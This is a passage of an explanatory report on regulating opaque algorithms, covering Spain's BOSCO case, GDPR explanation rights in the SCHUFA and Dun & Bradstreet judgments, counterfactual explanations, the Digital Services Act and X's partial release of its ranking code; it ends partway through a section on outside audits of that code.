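# Governing opaque algorithms: regulation, audit access and transparency duties

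## What makes an algorithm opaque and who needs to see what

An opaque algorithm is an automated procedure whose workings are unknown to the people who rely on it, are affected by it or oversee it. Banks use them to score borrowers, employers to sift job applications, social media companies to order what each user sees, and governments to decide who gets a benefit. Over the past decade or so, lawmakers and courts have developed legal tools for examining these algorithms. Some entitle affected people to an explanation or require operators to publish information. Others give regulators, auditors or researchers access to the systems. The newest place duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and are built into many products. Many of the problems with these tools arise because the information goes to people who cannot use it.

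A Spanish program called BOSCO shows several of the difficulties. It decides which households get the *bono social*, a discount on the electricity bill for vulnerable customers, and gives no reasons when it rejects someone. Civio, a Spanish foundation that does journalism and campaigns for open government, had built a web tool that told people whether they qualified. Some users reported that BOSCO had refused them even though the tool had found them eligible. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, while the government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the complicated procedure and the unexplained rejections as well as the software.

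Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code in 2018 and got no answer. Spain's transparency council then granted Civio the technical documentation and test results but withheld the code on intellectual property grounds, and two courts sided with the government. One official had warned that outsiders with the code might mine cryptocurrency at the ministry's headquarters. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings. Civio (2025) reported that the judges accepted that disclosure can carry risks but held that courts must weigh specific risks in each case. The judges gave weight to BOSCO's power to decide by itself, which means a single error can deny the discount to thousands of people. They also observed that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work.

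At the end of 2025 Civio still did not have BOSCO's source code. According to Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, it has since moved on to preparing requests for algorithms in social security and the public employment services. In 2019, without the code, Civio had already revealed errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from the aid, as it recounts in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The code may still show whether there are more errors.

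### Three sources of opacity

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons an algorithm can be opaque. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state hides how the algorithm works to protect an advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code. The third is that the algorithm can be too complex for even experts to understand. A machine-learning system derives its rule from data, and the rule may consist of a mass of numerical weights that do not correspond to any reasoning a person would follow.

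A disclosure law can remove secrecy. It helps only indirectly when readers lack the knowledge to understand the material, by requiring plain language or by sending the material to someone trained to read it. It does very little about complexity. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that the source code of a machine-learning system exposes the learning method but not the rule the system learned from its data, so a reviewer with the code alone learns almost nothing about how the system decides. Legislators have to address that kind of opacity in other ways, such as requiring tests of how the system behaves or forbidding its use for some decisions.

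BOSCO is an easy case by this measure. Officials wrote down eligibility rules, and programmers turned them into software that other people can read. The same court order against a lender with a large machine-learning model would reveal much less. It helps to ask early which kind of opacity is involved, because an operator that wants to keep a secret has an incentive to describe it as complexity.

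### The argument over transparency

*The Black Box Society*, by the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015), makes the best-known case for opening these systems up. It covers credit scoring, web search and finance, where firms know a great deal about people who know almost nothing about the firms. Pasquale compared this to a one-way mirror and described three ways of maintaining it. "Real" secrecy is a barrier, such as a password. Legal secrecy is an obligation to keep quiet, which a contract or statute can impose. Obfuscation means burying the information, as when a firm answers a request with 30 million pages of documents. He argued that nobody can correct faulty data or a bad model that stays hidden, and that hidden conduct rarely makes voters angry enough to demand real penalties. A $22.5 million fine on Google, which the US Federal Trade Commission presented as a record, equaled about four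 hours of the company's revenue.

Pasquale called for more than disclosure. He wrote that financiers had responded to disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated, and he wanted regulators to limit that complexity where it brought no real gain in efficiency.

Rubel (2016), in a review of *The Black Box Society*, distinguished two reasons for disclosing how algorithms work to the people they affect. The first is that people who can see how a firm scores them might use the knowledge to get better treatment. This prediction may be false, and stricter regulation with no disclosure to individuals might do more for them. The second is that respect for people may require that secret algorithms not govern their lives, in which case the operator owes them the information whether or not it benefits them. Anyone drafting a right to an explanation has to choose between these reasons, at least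 tacitly. Evidence that hardly anybody uses the explanations would count heavily against a right justified by its practical benefits, but hardly at all against one grounded in respect.

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) challenges the assumption that whoever can see a system can understand and control it, and sets out ten limits of transparency. Several concern power. Exposure changes conduct only if the exposed party has something to fear from it, and data brokers have so far had little to fear. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the material, interpret it and judge its significance. Other limits are technical. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the fault lay. A system that keeps learning may also have changed by the time anyone has read about it.

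Ananny and Crawford argue that overseers should look at the institutions and people around the code as well as inside the system. Their diagnosis holds up well, and Civio's case, which it won but came away from with nothing, is a fair illustration of their point about power. But their remedy is thin, because they offer questions to ask about a system and no procedure that a regulator could follow.

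Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They added that it can do harm, since tax cheats who know which entries trigger an audit will avoid them. One of their examples is the US diversity visa lottery, which distributes a limited number of visas at random. If the State Department published the lottery program, outsiders still could not reproduce the result, because such a program draws new random numbers on every run. A corrupt official could rerun it until a favoured applicant won, and the published code would show no sign of this.

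Their proposal is to build systems that can prove certain facts about themselves. The operator should be able to show that:

- it applied the same rule to everyone;
- it settled and recorded the rule before it knew who the applicants were;
- each decision follows from the rule and the inputs;
- no interested party controlled any random choice.

Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for consistently applying a rule that was fixed in advance, and an agency can demonstrate it without publishing the rule. Before it decides any case, the agency computes a short string of characters from its secret rule and publishes the string, which does not reveal the rule. If a court later orders the agency to produce the rule, the judge can check it against the string to confirm that nobody has changed it. Further cryptographic proofs can show that a particular decision followed the rule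 without revealing it.

Proving procedural regularity shows only that a rule was applied consistently, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. If the Spanish ministry had sealed BOSCO in this way, it could have proved that every applicant faced the same program, including its errors. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, made this objection about bias. Bias often originates in social processes outside the code, so constraints that a designer fixes in advance cannot guarantee its absence. Kim defended the older method of examining inputs and outputs to see whether a system disadvantages some group. Kroll and colleagues had ranked that method as the least powerful one available because it seldom identifies a cause. They are right about that limitation, but a regulator may not need to know the cause when deciding whether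 to open an investigation.

### Who needs to see what

*Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. In practice there are at least five audiences, and they want different things.

**The affected person** needs to know why the decision was made, whether the data behind it were correct and how to contest it. A refused BOSCO applicant would find the sentence "your income is above the limit" much more useful than the code. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed a right to this general kind of explanation in a 2025 credit-scoring judgment. But individual explanations don't reveal discrimination, because it shows up only across many cases and each person sees one.

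**The public**, which here includes journalists and campaigners, has to judge whether a system works tolerably and whether it should exist. Performance figures are often more useful for this than code. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* gives the example of nH Predict, an algorithm at issue in a lawsuit over denied health insurance coverage. According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one in five hundred patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so nine in ten is a poor estimate of the error rate for all denials. Even so, anyone who saw both figures would suspect a problem, and publishing them would not reveal any proprietary code.

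**The regulator** needs evidence that will survive a challenge in court. It therefore needs the power to demand documents, code and data that the operator would not publish, and to question the staff who can explain them.

**The hired auditor** needs much of the same material for the narrower job of checking the system against stated criteria and signing a report that others will rely on. A non-disclosure agreement resolves most worries about trade secrets, but the auditor still depends on the company that pays the fee.

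**Independent researchers** want to study questions that the regulator has not thought of or that the company would rather avoid. To do so, they need both data and the freedom to publish what they find.

The main legal tools serve these audiences at different moments and at different people's expense. Individual laws depart from the usual pattern in places.

| Tool | Who receives the information | What they receive | When | Who pays |
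|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to an individual | The affected person | Reasons for the decision | After the decision, often on request | The operator; also the person, if the dispute goes to court |
| Public disclosure | Anyone | Descriptions, performance figures, advertising archives, occasionally source code | Before or during use | The operator (for a public body, the taxpayer) |
| Outside testing | Whoever runs the test | The system's outputs for chosen inputs | During use, with or without the operator's consent | The tester |
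| Inspection | The regulator | Documents, code, data, answers from staff | During use, usually on suspicion | The regulator, sometimes out of fees from the companies it supervises |
| Mandatory audit | The auditor; then the regulator or the public, through a report | Internal records and test results | At fixed intervals, commonly every year | The operator |
| Researcher access | Approved researchers | Non-public data for a stated project | After an authority approves the project | The platform for supplying data; the researcher's funder for the study |
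| Duties on developers of general-purpose AI | The regulator, firms that build on the model and, in part, the public | Documentation of training, testing and risks | Before release, with later updates | The developer |

The operator pays for most of these tools, which saves public money but also lets the operator influence what the recipient sees. Outside testers avoid that influence, but they see the least of the system.

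### How the Digital Services Act is built

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation, combines most of these tools. It covers online platforms of every size, with stricter rules for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The stricter rules apply once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has formally designated a service. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Google, Meta, X, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando among the companies and services concerned, and the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed.

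A designated service must assess its "systemic risks", meaning the types of societal harm listed in the Act that arise from the service's design, algorithms, functioning or use. These include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of them, so the platform is the first to judge what counts as a serious risk on its own service.

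The platform must reduce the risks it finds in that assessment and submit to independent audits at its own expense. It must also explain its algorithms to regulators, give researchers access to data and keep a public archive of the advertisements it has carried. A recommender system is the software that selects and orders what each user sees, and the platform must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. According to the European Commission's summary for citizens, *The Digital Services Act*, a platform that removes someone's post must explain why, and the user can appeal to the platform or to an out-of-court body.

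The Commission enforces the special regime for very large platforms, which pay it an annual supervisory fee. National authorities enforce the rules for everyone else. One authority in each member state acts as the Digital Services Coordinator and decides which researchers may receive non-public data from the very large platforms.

A case against a very large platform can begin with a request for information. The Commission may then open an investigation, issue a preliminary finding and adopt a final decision, which can order changes to the service and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Until the final decision, the company can settle by offering binding commitments. If it ignores a decision, it faces further penalties for each day of delay. Peers puts the ceiling for these at 5% of worldwide annual turnover per day, but the more usual reading is 5% of average *daily*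 turnover. Blocking a service altogether is very unlikely, since it requires a court's involvement and something close to a refusal to remove illegal content. The courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the Act.

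## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

In the EU, a lender whose software rejects an applicant must be able to explain the result to that person. The duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. For almost seven years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

### What the GDPR requires

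Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

Companies often answer that a human was involved in the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a clerk who signs off whatever the software produces does not count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud.

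Software may still make a decision alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "decision" may cover more than credit and jobs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, wrote in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a recommender system's choice of content for a user might be a decision under Article 22, especially where the consequences can be serious. The wording is cautious ("it cannot be excluded"), and the guidelines do not bind courts. If a court adopted this view, a platform whose feed kept showing dieting videos to a teenager with an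 eating disorder might need one of Article 22's three grounds, and might owe the teenager an explanation of how it ranked the videos.

Articles 13 to 15 require a company to tell a person that it makes automated decisions of this kind, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for that person. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 whenever the person asks.

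Someone who wants to fight a refusal would normally proceed like this:

1. Ask the company under Article 15 for a copy of the data, including any score, and for an explanation. The company has a month to answer, or up to three for complex requests, and normally cannot charge.
2. If the data are wrong, demand a correction.
3. Ask for a human to look at the decision again, and contest it.
4. If the company refuses or sends an empty answer, complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, where a claim for compensation is also possible.

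The third step is the weakest because the GDPR does not specify how the human should review the case, and nothing requires the reviewer to reach a different result.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The binding articles of the General Data Protection Regulation never mention a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that a recital cannot create a right by itself. The European Parliament had wanted the phrase in the binding text, but the negotiators left it out. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before any decision exists, so a company can only describe how its system works in general. Article 15 uses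 the same words, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read it the same way. On this view, people had a right to be informed about a system but not to learn why it had refused them.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it. At a minimum, it must let them exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with a full account of it and their own data can work out why they got their result.

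Wachter and her co-authors were more convincing on the drafting history, but Selbst and Powles were more convincing on purpose, to which EU courts give a lot of weight. Their point about full accounts works less well for large models, because almost nobody could trace a refusal through thousands of numerical weights.

The first judgment to settle part of this question concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied the score and that the banks made the decisions.

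In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because the credit bureau would not owe one and the bank would not have one to give. The judges also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it. They did not define "draws strongly", so a lender that weighs a score against payslips and an interview can still argue that it falls outside the rule.

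### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began with a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. A mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

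In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the firm had broken the law by neither explaining the score properly nor adequately justifying its failure to do so. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to act. The City said the firm had already complied, although the firm had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK had to sue again to have the ruling enforced.

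The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the firm owed CK. The expert said it should include the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which it treated different data alike. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information the firm had sent her showed a very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

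The Vienna court then referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in February 2025. It held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. The right is meant to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons.

A company does not normally have to disclose its formula to meet this duty, and disclosing it would not meet the duty. The judges reasoned that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. But the company still has to give an explanation, however complex the system is. It must describe the procedure and principles it *actually applied*, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A general description of the system is therefore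 not enough. If the profile behind CK's refusal differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The judges held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but should not leave the person with no information.

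This procedure is sensible because someone outside the company gets to see the alleged secret. But the applicant may have to trust an official's word that the explanation matches the system. The procedure also starts only once somebody complains, and a company that answers every request with "trade secret" will deter most people from complaining, since they are unlikely to litigate for years over a phone contract.

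The judgment largely supported Selbst and Powles, since it tied "meaningful" to what a person needs to contest a decision. Wachter and her co-authors correctly expected the right to an explanation to be narrow. The judges confirmed it for decisions within Article 22, so it may not apply when a human takes a real part in the decision.

### Which explanation helps

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 4 for each year at the current address, and adds 60 if the applicant has never missed a payment. The pass mark is 570. An applicant with three years at the address and one missed payment scores 500 + 12 = 512, so the lender refuses the application. Without the missed payment, the same applicant would have scored 572.

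The lender could truthfully send any of these explanations:

| Explanation | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| "You scored 512 and needed 570." | Almost nothing |
| "We considered your payment record and your time at your address." | Check both facts, without knowing which one mattered |
| The formula itself | Work out the answer here; with 300 factors, probably nothing |
| "Without the missed payment you would have scored 572 and passed." | Check the payment record, and if it is wrong, have it corrected and ask for a new decision |
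| "After 17 and a half years at your address you would have passed." | Wait 14 and a half years |

The last two are counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 to help people without showing them the model's inner workings. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* the scoring rule, the task is to find the data *x′* closest to *x* for which *f(x′)* reaches the pass mark. Anyone who can run the model can do this search. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested something very similar when it told the Vienna court that it could accept as sufficient an account of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

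Which counterfactual is "closest" is partly a matter of judgment, however. To compare a missed payment with 14 and a half years at an address, somebody has to decide how many years a missed payment is worth. The lender usually decides. Both explanations would be true, so a lender that doesn't want people to question its payment data could choose the one about the address. A regulator could address this by requiring lenders to offer several counterfactuals, starting with facts the applicant can check or change.

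A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee future approval. With a clean record, the applicant would have passed by only two points, so the same person would still fail if the lender raised the pass mark to 575. And the letter doesn't show whether a missed payment should count as much as 15 years at one address.

### Other laws that require reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal notice has to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau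 and disclose the score, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said in 2022 that a lender cannot avoid giving specific reasons by using a model too complex to yield them.

These notices reach far more people than the GDPR right, because they also cover human decisions and people receive them without a legal dispute. They can contain very little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and it suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

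The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. Suppose that average is 20 years at the address, worth 80 points, and that nine in ten applicants have never missed a payment, for an average of 54 points. The refused applicant is then 68 points behind on address and 54 behind on payments, so address comes first. Another is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If they all have clean records and four years at their address, the applicant is 4 points behind on address and 60 behind on payments, so payments come first. Both factors would appear in this letter anyway, but if there were fifty factors and room for only four reasons, the method would determine which factors were left out.

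Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by level of risk, fills some of the gap that SCHUFA left. It covers decisions based on the output of most "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit, hiring and public benefits, even if a human took the final step. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not generally treat software as AI if it only executes rules that people wrote, so a program like BOSCO would probably fall outside Article 86 but remain subject to the GDPR.

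Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have since changed the timetable for high-risk systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, a deal of 7 May 2026 provided for fixed start dates for the related duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for rules of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the definition of high-risk systems, so anyone refused credit in late 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

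The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, is the most demanding of these laws. It protects people who work through companies such as Uber, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes *or supports*, and the platform must provide a contact person who can discuss it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Only a human may decide to close or suspend an account. There is almost no experience yet of how well these rules work, because the deadline has only just passed.

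| Law | Which decisions | Who explains | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated ones with serious effects | The decision-maker, or a firm whose score it draws on strongly | On request, the procedure and principles applied to their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on most high-risk AI systems, even if a human decides | The organisation using the system | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
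| US credit rules | Refusals and other adverse credit decisions, by human or machine | The lender | The principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| Platform Work Directive | Those that an automated system takes or supports | The platform | An explanation on request, and automatic written reasons for the most serious decisions |

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. As of early December 2026 it has not changed Article 22. The part that amends the AI Act moved ahead separately, and the part that amends the GDPR is still under negotiation.

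The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make such decisions, but only on the three existing grounds. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March the member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seemed to agree. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure.

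A milder amendment was back by June. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) kept the wording about a right but adopted the Commission's looser approach to contracts, under which a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The contract change is likely to matter more than the argument over prohibition and permission. At present, a lender that could easily have a clerk review applications may struggle to show that it needs full automation, and the amendment would remove that difficulty. It would not change the paragraph on human intervention and the right to contest.

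The Commission's proposed change to access requests could do more damage to explanations. It would have let companies refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". CK wanted to know why she could not have a phone contract, and a company's lawyer might well have called that another purpose. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the package by the news site netzpolitik.org, points out that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The Council's June draft is considerably safer for people with an honest dispute, because it would require the company to show that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal to demand compensation.

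The governments negotiated until 21 October, when they agreed on the position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides can start negotiating a final text only after that.

### A true explanation can miss the pattern

Suppose the same lender assesses 200 applicants who have never missed a payment. Each starts with 560 points and needs two and a half years at their address to pass. Of the 100 who grew up in the area, 90 have lived at their address that long, compared with 40 of the 100 who are recent immigrants. The lender therefore refuses 10 people in the first group and 60 in the second.

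All 70 refused applicants get the same letter: "With two and a half years at your address, you would have passed." It is accurate, short and easy to understand, and it would probably satisfy the Court of Justice. But the applicants can't tell from it that the rule refuses immigrants six times as often as others, or whether time at an address predicts repayment well enough to justify the difference.

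People can pool their letters, and drivers' organisations have done something like this with data from access requests. Pooling takes a lot of work, and the people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so the results are better for suggesting a difference between groups than for measuring it. The Platform Work Directive instead requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and to involve workers' representatives. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps to prevent it, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

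## Publishing how a system works

An explanation to one applicant can't show how a lender treats everyone else. Published information is supposed to help because anyone can read it, including journalists, rivals and people who have never dealt with the operator. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish, among other things, a passage in their terms and conditions and a searchable archive of advertisements. It does not require them to publish source code, though X has voluntarily released a lot of its own.

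Readers usually have to trust that what an operator publishes is true and complete. Disclosure is more useful when it gives them something to compare those claims with.

### What platforms must tell their users

Article 27 of the DSA covers all but the smallest online platforms. A platform must list the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The list must include the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any settings that let users change the result. If users can choose between several feeds, the option to switch must be easy to reach from the feed.

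Platforms typically write that a feed depends on the accounts someone follows, the posts they have liked and how popular a post is. Users can infer that liking a video will probably bring them more similar videos, but not how many more, because the Act does not require platforms to give numbers. The same description would fit nearly any feed that ranks by predicted engagement.

A reader also cannot tell whether the list is complete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found extra routes in X's published code for retrieving posts and videos that the company has marked as "evergreen". They argue that if those routes are live, the marking would plausibly count as a main parameter that X has to disclose. The published code switches them off by default, but only X knows the live settings.

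Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Platforms usually meet this requirement with a list of posts from followed accounts, newest first, but a list of the most-watched videos in a country would also comply. Users can check for themselves whether the option exists and how many taps it takes to find.

In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that platforms offering this choice should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled feed, and respect what they choose. It said platforms should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile users while the non-profiled feed is on. Users can check most of this themselves, but checking whether the profiling has stopped requires access to the company's systems.

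Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over how Facebook and Instagram let users choose their feed. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that both apps made the feed that does not use profiling hard to find and switched people back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. It ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to remember it, and Meta appealed. The group needed no inside information to make its case because users can see these features. This is an advantage of requiring platforms to offer users an option rather than describe how a system works.

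### Advertising archives and fair ranking

Under Article 39, a very large platform's advertising archive must be searchable and keep each advertisement for a year after its last appearance. Each entry must show the advertisement, on whose behalf it ran, who paid for it, when it ran, which groups the advertiser tried to reach or exclude, and how many people saw it, with a breakdown by member state.

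Anyone can test an advertising archive for gaps by looking up an advertisement they have seen, such as one for a fraudulent investment. Mozilla and the Finnish firm CheckFirst ran tests of this kind for *Full Disclosure* (2024), which covered 11 companies, and found serious gaps. Enforcement took until December 2025, when the European Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok to improve its archive. On the same day, it fined X, partly because of defects in X's archive.

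Even a complete archive does not show how the platform's software decides who within the advertiser's chosen target group sees an advertisement. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concluded that the DSA had so far failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' efforts to stop their advertising systems from harming people are effective.

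The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that the EU adopted alongside the DSA, also regulates ranking. It applies to "gatekeepers", a few very large companies, such as Google, Amazon and Booking.com's owner, that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above other firms' similar products, and requires the conditions for ranking to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Gatekeepers must also publish an overview of how they profile consumers, drawn from a description that an independent auditor has checked.

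These rules have a better audience than the DSA's, because a hotel that drops from third place to thirtieth on a booking site will notice and has money at stake. But it often can't find out why. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) list fifteen objectives that could pull a ranking away from independent advice, including selling the platform's own products, making room for advertisements and keeping users dependent on the platform. Outsiders often can't tell which of these is affecting a ranking. Franck and Peitz also note that the DMA does not regulate the power to recommend as such. A feed that spreads outrage may comply with Article 6(5) if it does not favour the gatekeeper's own products.

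### X publishes its code

Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

The central calculation is simple. The system collects about 1,500 candidate posts, and a trained model predicts how likely the user is to like each one, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

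score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give some of X's 2023 ranking weights: 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Under these weights, a post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.135 + 0.05 = 0.185. It ranks above a post with a 30% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which scores 0.15. X has since cut the reply weight to 5. If the like weight stayed the same, the first post would score 0.10 and rank below the second. The code is identical in both cases, so a reader who had it without the weights could not tell which post would rank higher.

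Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, pointed out in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023) that the code Twitter published did not contain the weights. Platforms change them often and store them separately, so Twitter had to publish them in another file. Twitter also left out the trained models and the data behind them to protect user privacy, so nobody could run the ranker to find out why a particular post had appeared. It also withheld the code for training the models that detect most kinds of rule-breaking content.

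The release revealed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Twitter had advertised a boost for subscribers' replies but not for their ordinary posts. The effect on readership depends on which other posts are competing and how people react, so a score four times as high does not mean four times as many readers.

Later releases have moved in both directions:

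| Release | What X added | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code; the weights, separately | The trained models, their data, live settings and most code for detecting rule-breaking |
| September 2025 | Code connecting X's language model, Grok, to ranking and filtering | Live weights, trained models, Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | A rewritten system in which a Grok-based model makes the predictions | Weights, training data, the trained model |
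| May 2026 | A version people can run, with a small trained model | The model X really uses |
| August 2026 | Weights, more filters, and a tool that shows some users the labels on their posts | The model X really uses and some of the instructions for its spam detection |

In January 2026 X removed the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release gave a pretense of transparency without making an audit possible. Gregor Wiedemann similarly argued in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code reveals less than one might assume, because a large model controls the selection.

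Musk had promised new code every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026), but X did not keep to that schedule. The code's public history contained only three entries when X (2026) described the May release. The August release was much larger. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that people could now run some of the systems themselves, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot reposted as *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

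### What outsiders could establish

Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version, about 615,000 lines of code. They worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to whatever produced it. When a decision depended on something X had not released, they recorded a dead end. They also checked whether the live feed's code could reach each component, and excluded any it could not.

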